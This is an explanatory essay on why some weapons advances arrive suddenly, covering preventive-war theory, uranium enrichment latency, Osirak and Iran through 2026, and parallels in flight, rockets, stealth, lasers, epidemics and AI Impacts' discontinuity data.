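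Von Neumann's argument depends on the claim that war was inevitable. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if the Cold War had a 90 percent chance of ending in thermonuclear war, von Neumann was right and the world was very lucky. If mutual deterrence made peace likely, following his advice would have killed millions of people to prevent an unlikely war. The peaceful outcome favours the second view, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was.

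Preventive war had other supporters, including some senior officers, but it never became American policy. In September 1950 the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he was ready to bomb Soviet nuclear sites. Earlier that year NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, had rejected a surprise attack as morally repugnant to many Americans. It also concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not surrender after such an attack and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. Moral objections and military weakness were both reasons not to attack, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

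### A few bombs can be enough

The Soviet Union built up its arsenal slowly. By later estimates, it had only about five bombs at the end of 1950, but its first test had already led Truman to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

How suddenly a bomb changes a state's position therefore depends on what the state wants to do with it. The United States would have needed hundreds of bombs, and aircraft that could get through, to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. A government that only wants to deter an invasion needs far fewer, since a rival has to worry about losing even one or two cities. For such a government, a first test can change the position at once. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, argues that if Iran tested one bomb successfully, its potential to make eight more weapons would be a "formidable strategic deterrent".

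### Nuclear latency

Many countries could build a bomb fairly quickly but have not done so, a condition called nuclear latency. Japan, with its large stock of plutonium and its advanced nuclear industry, is the usual example. A latent state may have no plan to build a weapon, but its rivals still have to consider how fast it could build one.

Uranium enrichment shows how a country can move gradually toward a bomb without having a weak bomb along the way. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. Reaching 5 percent, the level most power reactors use, removes about 860 of the 993 unwanted atoms. At 20 percent, about 28 unwanted atoms remain, and at 90 percent, fewer than one. A country therefore does most of the sorting while enriching to levels that have ordinary civilian uses.

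Arms-control specialists express this as a share of the total effort needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to about 90 percent. The table combines figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), Goldston, and the physicist Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*.

| Enrichment level | Share of the effort already done | Source |
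|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | Holdren |
| 20% | About 90% | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
| 60% | 97% | Holdren |
| 60% | 99% | Goldston |

The two estimates for 60 percent differ because Goldston and Holdren chose slightly different end points and assumptions. These shares cover only enrichment, and a country with enough weapons-grade uranium still has to make a weapon from it.

A country that has done 99 percent of the enrichment has therefore spent most of the money and time but has no nuclear weapon. It also has little reason to stop and build a weak bomb, since doing so would save so little. The Manhattan Project followed the same pattern in secret, but inspectors can measure a declared stockpile and report on it every few months. Latency can thus partly substitute for the missing intermediate weapon, because rivals can see the enrichment level rise even though they will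 never see a weak bomb.

Observers often turn what they see into a "breakout time", the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that this number matters only if a government decides to pursue nuclear weapons, and that governments are unlikely to base that decision on breakout time. Even when a country's breakout time is short, its rivals still have to guess whether it intends to build a bomb.

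### Why a sudden shift tempts rivals to attack

War is costly for both sides, so two governments with similar views of their chances should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), a political scientist, explains some of the exceptions as commitment problems, in which one side cannot make a believable promise about its future behaviour. He finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

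A simple example shows why speed matters. Suppose two states, A and B, both claim an oilfield that will produce 100 units of income a year for ten years. A war would settle who owns the field and would cost each side 50 units. This year A has an even chance of winning, but B is working on a bomb. Once B has it, A's chance falls to 10 percent.

If A fights now, it can expect half of 1,000, minus 50, which is 450. If A waits, B can hand over at most this year's 100. Next year the field will have 900 left, and A could expect only 40 from fighting (10 percent of 900, minus 50), so B has no reason to offer more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140 to A.

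| | A's chance falls from 50% to 10% in one year | A's chance falls by 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A of fighting now | 450 | 450 |
| Most that B can give A this year | 100 | 100 |
| Value to A of fighting next year | 40 | 355 |
| Total value to A of waiting | 140 | 455 |

War would leave B with only 450 as well, so B would like to avoid it. B could promise A a generous share for the next ten years, which would make both better off, but A couldn't make B keep the promise once B had the bomb. If A's chance of winning instead falls by five percentage points a year, A does slightly better by waiting each year until its chance reaches 10 percent. The total shift in power is the same in both columns, but only the sudden shift causes a war.

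Gradual change can also lead to war, although a weapon with no weak version makes the problem worse. If A's chance fell by six points in the first year, waiting would be worth 446 and A would do slightly better to fight. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows more generally that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay.

B also has the simpler option of giving up the bomb. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not do this more often, since governments have sometimes accepted demilitarised zones or abandoned weapons programmes to reassure their rivals. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give an answer based on what rivals can see. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. If A can see B's investment clearly, A can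 threaten to attack, so B has no reason to start. But if B can hide the work, it may hope to finish a bomb before A finds out. Because A knows this, it may attack even without conclusive evidence that B is building one.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a research summary for general readers in Political Violence at a Glance, describes the research's main example, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. Such mistakes are more likely when a weapon shows no visible signs before it is ready, because a rival that waits for proof may not get it until a full-power test.

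The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe reach a related result about new weapons in general. They find that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, lasting and likely to happen. A nuclear bomb causes a large and lasting shift, so the chance of war can depend heavily on how likely a rival thinks the attempt to build one is to succeed.

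Historically, the temptation has often been too weak to cause an attack. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no rival bombed their nuclear plants before they got them. American officials considered attacking nuclear sites in China before its first test in 1964, and in North Korea in 1994, but decided against it both times because they feared a wider war. In the example, a wider war would raise A's losses from fighting now far above 50.

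### Iraq in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and Iraq had not yet started up. Iran had bombed the site the previous September but done little damage. Iraq was years away from a bomb, so the attack came long before any sudden shift in power.

Israel's government argued that bombing the Osirak reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Its deadline for attacking without unacceptable harm was therefore much earlier than its deadline for preventing a bomb. Preventive-war models usually focus on how much power will shift, but the expected increase in the harm an attack would cause seems to explain the timing of the Osirak strike better.

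The raid also removed the part of Iraq's nuclear programme that rivals could watch most easily. Osirak was a declared reactor, open to international inspectors and French technicians. After losing it, Iraq expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and other governments learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, this loss of visibility makes a later attack on weak evidence more likely. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

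### Iran from 2025 to December 2026

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep only a small stock. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits step by step and began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began. By the agency's measure, that was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it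 further. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, but the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

Debs and Monteiro's theory fits this well, since the attackers acted on what Iran could do, without proof that it had decided to do it. The timing is harder to explain, because Iran had already been enriching to 60 percent for four years without anyone bombing its enrichment plants. One change was that attacking had become less risky. In 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and greatly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supported partly to deter an Israeli attack. As with Osirak, attacking then carried less risk than it might later.

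The bombing left Iran's rivals knowing less about its programme. Until June 2025 the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed ones, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency told member states that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

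A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) reports that preventing an Iranian bomb was among President Trump's main reasons for the war. After more than five months of conflict, officials and experts told Jakes that it might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. UN inspectors thought Iran had probably kept enough highly enriched uranium for as many as ten bombs. Two rounds of bombing had destroyed much of the equipment, but it was still unclear what had happened to the uranium, which had already been through most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

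A bargain could remove that material. In March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran had offered to dilute it. Goldston calculates that the uranium enriched to 60 percent represented about half of the enrichment work in Iran's stockpile, so diluting it would be a large and measurable concession. It would also partly answer Chadefaux's question, because Iran would be giving up some of its future power to reassure its rivals. In June the United States and Iran agreed to a memorandum that called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026).

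The memorandum did not solve the commitment problem on either side. Iran could dilute its stockpile and enrich again later, perhaps at a plant inspectors have never seen. The United States could lift sanctions and later restore them, or resume bombing once Iran had less to bargain with. Araghchi told a Qatari television station on 6 December that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation midway, either by starting a war or violating agreements, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He also said Iran had not closed the path of diplomacy.

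By then the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. In October Vice President JD Vance had demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. In November Iran raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had demanded that Iran let inspectors back in. On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026).

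Five days later Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, saying that no binding international agreement set one, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). A low ceiling would lengthen Iran's path to a bomb but would not undo all its progress, because so much of the effort goes into the first few percent. It would reassure Iran's rivals only if inspectors could check how much uranium Iran had and where it was, which they could not do in December 2026.

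## Aircraft, rockets, stealth, lasers and contagion: other thresholds since 1919

Steady progress in uranium enrichment brings a benefit only at the end. The same was true of long-distance flight, which involves no chain reaction. Aircraft flew faster and farther every few years after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly all the way across.

### The Atlantic in 1919

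Ships held that record until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified Vickers Vimy bomber. *A Transatlantic Tale* (Hadaway, 2019) gives the flight time as 15 hours and 57 minutes, and the University of Cambridge's *The first non-stop transatlantic air crossing* gives the distance as 1,890 miles. They therefore averaged about 118 miles per hour, roughly four times the fastest liner's average of about 30. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (AI Impacts, 2019) equates that jump to 351 years of earlier progress.

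Aircraft speed made no such jump. AI Impacts (2015) found that airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate only once, in 1956. The next table shows how the speed and distance records grew. Different aircraft usually held the two records.

| Year | Fastest speed (mph) | Longest flight (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 38 | 24 |
| 1909 | 48 | 146 |
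| 1910 | 68 | 363 |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 |
| 1919 | 191 | 1,884 |

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1905 was already faster than any liner, but it could fly only 24 miles, and the shortest useful Atlantic crossing is about 1,600. Over the next fourteen years aircraft became even faster relative to ships, but they did not enter the record for Atlantic crossing speed because none had made the crossing.

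Aircraft speeds were improving quickly, so the jump grew with each year that aircraft lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' first aircraft had been able to cross in 1903 at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. In February 1914 the German pilot Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles in a little over 16 hours, or about 65 miles per hour. With enough fuel, an aircraft like his would have crossed at twice the liners' speed. By 1919 aircraft were four times as fast as the liners.

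The first flight across the Atlantic should not have surprised anyone who read the newspapers. The Daily Mail offered £10,000 for it in 1913, when the longest flight on record was about 635 miles. The war suspended the contest but gave governments a reason to pay for long-range bombers, and several teams were ready to try soon after the war ended.

A weak early version came a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, when an American flying boat crossed the Atlantic in stages. Its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, about twice as long as a fast liner needed. It therefore does not appear on a chart of record speeds.

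The Vimy was also a poor weapon. AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump in the speed of delivering military payloads as well as passengers, because it includes any system that could have carried a military payload. Korzekwa points out that anyone modifying a wartime bomber to cross the ocean had to put range ahead of everything else, including the ability to carry bombs. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and still crash-landed in a bog. The first bomber designed to carry bombs across an ocean and return, the American B-36, entered service in 1948, almost thirty years after their flight.

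### From the V-2 to the R-7

Rockets repeated the pattern at much higher speeds. The German V-2, first used in September 1944, carried a ton of explosive nearly 200 miles, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Postwar U.S. Rocketry*. The Soviet Union's postwar copy, the R-1, had a range of 270 kilometres (about 170 miles), according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet and Russian rocketry. The site's *The R-5 ballistic missile* gives a range of up to 1,200 kilometres for the R-5, which first flew in March 1953. In August 1957 the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, flew from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula on the Pacific coast.

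By Grace's rough calculation, the R-7 cut the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Aircraft speeds and rocket ranges had both increased gradually, so it is not obvious why the two together produced such a large change.

The explanation is that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. It has to be moving fast when its engines stop or it will come down too soon. We can work out how fast by treating the Earth as flat, ignoring the air and launching at 45 degrees, which gives the greatest range for a given launch speed:

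1. At 45 degrees the missile's horizontal speed equals its upward speed. Call each of them *u*.
2. Gravity, *g*, takes *u*/*g* seconds to stop the climb and the same time to bring the missile down, so the flight lasts 2*u*/*g*.
3. In that time the missile travels a distance *L* = *u* × 2*u*/*g*. Rearranging gives *u* = √(*gL*/2), the square root of half of gravity times range.
4. For a crossing of 1,600 miles, *L* is about 2.57 million metres. With *g* at 9.81 metres per second squared, *u* is about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots.

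The Earth's curvature lowers this somewhat. The last column of the next table accounts for this curvature, using the path that needs the least launch speed.

| Rocket or distance | Range (miles) | Speed over a flat Earth (knots) | Average speed over a round Earth (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 200 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| R-5 | 750 | 4,700 | 4,400 |
| Shortest Atlantic crossing | 1,600 | 6,900 | 6,100 |
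| R-7 | 5,000 | 12,200 | 9,300 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists a 1945 Lockheed Constellation airliner, at 288 knots, as the last major step in transatlantic crossing speed before the R-7 missile. A missile with eight times the Constellation's horizontal speed would fall to earth within 300 kilometres. A ballistic missile only a little faster than aircraft would therefore have landed in the sea, so no ballistic missile could have beaten the transatlantic record by a small margin.

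Grace adds that this did not make a jump inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, aircraft might have been as fast as rockets by the time rockets could cross an ocean. But rockets were improving faster, and anyone who plotted the two trends could have forecast that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had the range to cross one.

Some scientists forecast a transoceanic rocket twelve years before the R-7 flew. In 1945 the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán led a group that studied captured German research for the US Army Air Forces. In *Where We Stand*, von Kármán (1945) reported that German engineers had completed drawings and computations for a large booster that would launch a winged successor to the V-2 about 3,000 miles. His group concluded that a transoceanic rocket was feasible. He also saw that such a weapon would suit the atomic bomb, because the bomb's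 huge area of damage reduced the need for accuracy.

Range forces a jump in speed only if the weapon coasts without wings or engines. The winged rocket in the German plan was to reach 8,600 feet per second, a speed at which a wingless rocket would come down after about 435 miles. Wings would have let it glide the rest of the way and arrive more slowly.

Governments did try slower ways of crossing an ocean without a pilot. The decree that Stalin signed in February 1953 to start work on an intercontinental missile covered both ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, which fly on wings under power, according to the historian Siddiqi in *Documenting the Soviet ICBM Program*. One of the Soviet cruise missiles, Burya, reached about three times the speed of sound in tests between 1957 and 1960, faster than bombers but slower than ballistic missiles. The United States briefly fielded the Snark, a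 winged missile about as fast as a jet bomber, in 1961. Both countries dropped these weapons because ballistic missiles were faster and much harder to shoot down. An intermediate weapon was therefore possible, so this case is closer to claim (c), in which circumstances lead builders to skip the weak version, than to claim (a), in which physics rules it out.

The 14-hour figure somewhat overstates the jump for air forces, because it is based on the speed of the Constellation, a propeller-driven airliner. In January 1957 three American B-52 jet bombers flew nonstop around the world, refuelling in the air, at an average of about 537 miles per hour. At that speed, a flight from Moscow to New York takes a little under nine hours. The R-7 was therefore about 22 times as fast as the best bomber of the time, compared with 35 times as fast as the airliner.

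The R-7's military effect came even more slowly. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile*, the first launch, in May 1957, failed when a fire in the tail led to an engine shutdown after about 100 seconds. The July rocket broke up after 33 seconds. In August, a rocket reached Kamchatka, but its dummy warhead disintegrated about ten kilometres above the target, and the same thing happened in September. No warhead reached the target area intact until 29 March 1958. The missile officially entered service in January 1960, with a total of six launch pads. Each launch took about two hours to prepare, five times as long as the flight to New York.

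The Soviet Union announced its long-range missile, the R-7, on 27 August 1957, but few people in the West paid attention until an R-7 put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October. By then the United States had been working on its own missile, Atlas, for several years. In early 1954 a committee under John von Neumann had advised the US Air Force that hydrogen warheads would soon be light enough for a missile of practical size and powerful enough to make up for poor aim. The first Atlas missiles were on alert by the end of October 1959, almost three months before the R-7 officially entered service.

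Shorter-range rockets were also weapons. The V-2 could hit London from the Dutch coast. In November 1953 the minister in charge of Soviet strategic weapons called for a nuclear-armed R-5 that could reach Europe, the Middle East and Japan. A missile that cannot cross the Atlantic still threatens everyone within its range, so the threshold that mattered to Americans hardly mattered to the French. The R-7's predecessors are as complete a set of intermediate forms as any weapon in this history has, and we miss them only if we measure progress by the time taken to cross an ocean.

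### Stealth aircraft

The threshold for stealth lay in the enemy's defences. A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echo. Because the waves spread as they travel, their strength falls with the square of the distance on the way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens in the same way on its return. The signal at the receiver therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, so the range at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects.

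A fourth root makes small improvements almost worthless. Cutting the reflection tenfold shortens the detection range by only 44 percent. A cut of 90 percent in range needs a reflection ten thousand times weaker. Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary aircraft at 200 miles, and a country guards its border with a line of such radars 100 miles apart:

| Reflection reduced by a factor of | Detection range (miles) | Warning if the aircraft flies straight at a radar at 600 mph (minutes) | Undetected gap between two radars (miles) |
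|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | None |
| 10 | 112 | 11 | None |
| 100 | 63 | 6 | None |
| 1,000 | 36 | 4 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 60 |

Detection range and warning time shrink smoothly as an aircraft's radar cross-section falls, but a gap opens in the radar line only when the detection range drops below 50 miles, half the distance between the radars. In this example, that requires cutting the cross-section by a factor of 256. An air force that had cut it by a factor of 200 would still face an unbroken line. Placing the radars closer together increases the reduction needed, so the threshold depends on the opponent's spending as well as on the aircraft.

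Early attempts to make aircraft reflect less radar produced small gains, as the formula predicts. In the late 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency and Lockheed tried to reduce the U-2 spy plane's radar reflection with wires and absorbent coatings. These made the plane heavier and reduced the altitude it could reach, and Soviet radars still tracked it. Lockheed then shaped the much faster A-12 partly to reflect less radar, but in 1967 North Vietnamese crews could still track it well enough to fire missiles at it.

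Better calculation made the large reductions possible. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from an object's edges. In the mid-1970s Lockheed's engineers used it in a computer program that predicted the radar reflection of an aircraft made of flat panels. They tested models on a pole in front of a radar, then built two small, unarmed aircraft code-named Have Blue. The first flew in December 1977. Both eventually crashed, but by then they had shown that the shape worked in flight.

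The combat aircraft that followed, the F-117, first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. Commonly quoted but unofficial estimates put its radar reflection at the equivalent of about 0.003 square metres, compared with about 5 for an ordinary fighter. If they are right, a radar would detect it at about 16 percent of the range at which it would detect the ordinary fighter. In the Gulf War of 1991, F-117s flew about 1,300 missions, many of them over Baghdad. Iraq did not shoot down any, but Serbia shot one down in 1999.

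Lockheed's engineers went from a model on a pole to a test aircraft and then to a weapon, with a few years between each stage. Other governments saw much less of this. The American defence secretary announced in 1980 that the country could build aircraft that radar had great difficulty detecting, but the air force did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988, five years after it entered service. The aircraft seemed sudden to Iraq because of secrecy and the layout of Iraq's radars, even though it had been developed in stages.

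The fourth root also gave designers a reason to go for a very large reduction or none, as in claim (b), where a weak version isn't worth its drawbacks. The F-117's flat panels made it slow and hard to fly, and it could carry only two bombs. Nobody would accept those drawbacks for a 44 percent cut in detection range. Moderate stealth came after the extreme version, as with small nuclear weapons, and found a use where it required fewer sacrifices. The B-1B bomber, which entered service in 1986, reflects perhaps a hundredth as much as the older B-52. Bombers also carry jammers, transmitters that drown out the echo, and the power a jammer needs falls in direct proportion to the reflection, so a tenfold cut in reflection cuts the jamming power tenfold.

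### Lasers

A laser has a threshold as sharp as a nuclear chain reaction's. Light passes back and forth between two mirrors through a material whose atoms have absorbed energy from a lamp or an electric current. A passing light wave can make such an atom release its energy as more light of the same kind. Some light is lost on every trip, through the mirrors or by absorption. The device glows like an ordinary lamp unless the material adds more light than is lost, in which case the light grows on every trip and a beam appears.

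But the growth stops almost at once. As the light gets stronger it uses up the excited atoms faster, until each trip adds exactly as much light as it loses. In the terms of a chain reaction, a working laser pulls its own multiplication factor back to 1. The steady power of the beam is then roughly proportional to how far the input exceeds the threshold. For a laser with a threshold of 100 watts that turns 30 percent of any further input into light, the results are:

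| Input (watts) | Beam (watts) |
|---|---|
| 99 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 3 |
| 200 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 270 |

A laser that barely crosses the threshold produces a real beam, but a very weak one. Korzekwa recounts that Theodore Maiman's first laser, in May 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser had expected Maiman's design to work. His competitors were pursuing designs with clearer practical value that were much harder to get right, and he won partly because he was content to only demonstrate the principle.

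Lasers then improved fast. The highest intensity of artificial light had doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After 1960, by Korzekwa's figures, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years, an increase of at least a billionfold. Surgeons used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the first laser, and rangefinders followed a few years later.

None of this produced a laser weapon, because the most intense lasers release a little energy in an extremely short flash. To burn through the skin of a drone, a laser has to hold many kilowatts on one spot for several seconds. The machine also has to fit on a ship or truck and get rid of its own waste heat. A 100-kilowatt beam held on a target for five seconds delivers half a million joules, about as much energy as 120 grams of TNT. The beam is useful because it concentrates that energy on one small area, travels at the speed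 of light and uses a few dollars' worth of electricity.

Lasers reached high power quite early. By 1980 the United States had a chemical laser of about a megawatt, but it filled a building. It later put another chemical laser of that class into a Boeing 747, which destroyed a ballistic missile in a test in February 2010. The government cancelled the programme the following year, after spending about five billion dollars on it. Like the first American hydrogen device, these lasers were powerful enough to be weapons but were not practical to use as weapons.

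The lasers that did enter service were much weaker and ran on electricity:

| Laser | Country | Power (kilowatts) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaWS | United States | 30 | On the USS *Ponce* from 2014 to 2017 |
| LOCUST | United States | 20 | With the army overseas since the early 2020s |
| HELIOS | United States | About 60 | On the destroyer USS *Preble* |
| Iron Beam | Israel | About 100 | Handed to the armed forces in December 2025 |

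The strongest laser in the table came eleven years after the *Ponce*'s and has about three times its power, so power doubled roughly every six years. Weak lasers had buyers at each stage. From the late 1960s, American aircraft used very low-power lasers to mark targets for guided bombs, which changed bombing more than any beam weapon has so far. In 2024, before Iron Beam was ready, Israeli crews shot down dozens of drones with lasers less powerful than it. Results in the field have been uneven. The US Army sent 50-kilowatt lasers on armoured vehicles to the Middle East that same year and found that heat, dust and constant movement made them much harder to use than on test ranges.

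The laser appeared on a single day, but laser weapons took more than half a century to develop. A rival could learn from decades of published research, announced programmes and weaker versions.

### Contagion

Infectious diseases spread by a chain reaction, with the same threshold as a nuclear one. Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out. If it is above 1, an outbreak can grow until enough people are immune or change their behaviour.

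Below the threshold, one case leads on average to *R* further cases, those lead to *R*², and so on. Counting the first case, the average total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*). Above the threshold the sum has no limit, so textbooks instead calculate the share of a large population that eventually catches the disease. The simplest version assumes that nobody is immune at the start, everyone mixes evenly and nobody catches the disease twice.

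| *R* | Average total cases from one case | Share of the population infected in a large epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | None |
| 0.8 | 5 | None |
| 0.9 | 10 | None |
| 0.99 | 100 | None |
| 1.01 | No limit | 2% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% |

The average size of an outbreak rises steeply as *R* approaches 1, but it starts rising well before, which can warn health authorities. If the average cluster size rises from two people to five, *R* has risen from about 0.5 to about 0.8, although every cluster still dies out. Authorities need data on many clusters to detect the change, because cluster sizes vary enormously. Even with *R* at 0.9, about 40 percent of first cases infect nobody, if chance alone decides how many people each case infects. Fermi's team had the same kind of warning from its early piles, since at a multiplication factor of 0.87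 each neutron already led to a total of nearly eight.

Just above the threshold, an epidemic is small and may not happen at all. With *R* at 1.1, a single case has only about an 18 percent chance of starting an epidemic in the simple model. Otherwise the chain of infection dies out by chance. Cases also grow slowly, taking about 24 rounds of infection to increase tenfold, compared with between three and four when *R* is 2. The 80 rounds of fission in a bomb take less than a millionth of a second, but 24 rounds of infection, at days or weeks each, take months, during which people can stay at home, treat the sick and push *R* back below 1.

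### What is released just above the threshold

The arithmetic near a multiplication factor of 1 is much the same for neutrons, light and infections, and each process does very little when its factor barely exceeds 1. They differ in how far they grow before something stops them. A laser's own beam stops the growth almost immediately. An epidemic slows as people become immune or take precautions. A fission reaction can double dozens of times before the bomb flies apart, and because of the energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions, a bomb that goes only moderately past its threshold is already far stronger than TNT.

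A threshold makes a weapon's arrival sudden only if there is a large gain just above it. For aircraft and rockets, that gain was the speed they had built up before they could cross. It was close to nothing for aircraft in 1903 and fourfold by 1919. It could never have been small for a coasting missile, which needed the speed to reach the range.

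## 2014 to 2022: measuring how sudden weapons advances were

AI Impacts tried to measure how sudden such gains have been. Its *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) began as a short list of abrupt advances. The group published its totals in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in April 2020. To compare technologies as different as bombs and bridges, its researchers measured each advance in years of progress at the previous rate.

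### How the method works

The group collected around ninety suggestions of advances that might have been sudden. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from friends, readers and questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching the internet for pictures of abrupt graphs. The group also paid for examples, at $50 to $500 each, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each case they took up, the researchers followed the same steps:

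1. They chose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and collected past records.
2. They judged whether earlier progress looked more like a straight line, which adds the same amount each year, or like exponential growth, which adds the same percentage. Then they worked out the average rate.
3. They calculated how long progress at that rate would have taken to get from the previous record to the new one.
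4. They subtracted the years that had actually passed between the two records.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, and five have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a record that stays flat for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a single step has a jump of zero years.

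The researchers ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of 100 years or more large. A point that misses a line drawn through scattered data isn't very surprising, so they called a jump "robust" only if they judged that the new record clearly broke with the earlier trend.

The group measured the atomic bomb by its relative effectiveness factor. The group's trend for earlier explosives runs from gunpowder, at 0.5 in the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85 in 1942.

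1. The factor rose 3.7-fold in 1,142 years, or one doubling about every 605 years.
2. Going from 1.85 to the bomb's 4,500 is a rise of about 2,430-fold, or 11.25 doublings.
3. At 605 years each, 11.25 doublings take about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000.

The result depends heavily on gunpowder, because the researchers averaged the rate between the first and last points rather than fitting a line to all of them. They report that a straight-line trend, or an exponential one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The straight line actually gives far more, since an explosive that gained only 1.35 in 1,142 years would need about 3.8 million years to reach 4,500. Korzekwa instead estimates that chemical explosives improved by 20 percent in the century before 1945. At that rate, the jump equals about 4,300 years of progress. On any of these trends, chemical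 explosives would have taken longer to match the bomb than any period a government plans for.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The full search covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. (Grace begins her account of it with 37 but has 38 in her summary.) Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. The researchers counted 88 jumps from 63 events, because one event can show up in several trends. Ten of the events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

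| Event | Measure | Jump (years) | New record divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 5 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 5 to 6 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 2.5 |
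| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | 1.9 |
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Explosive power relative to weight | 7,000 | 2,400 |
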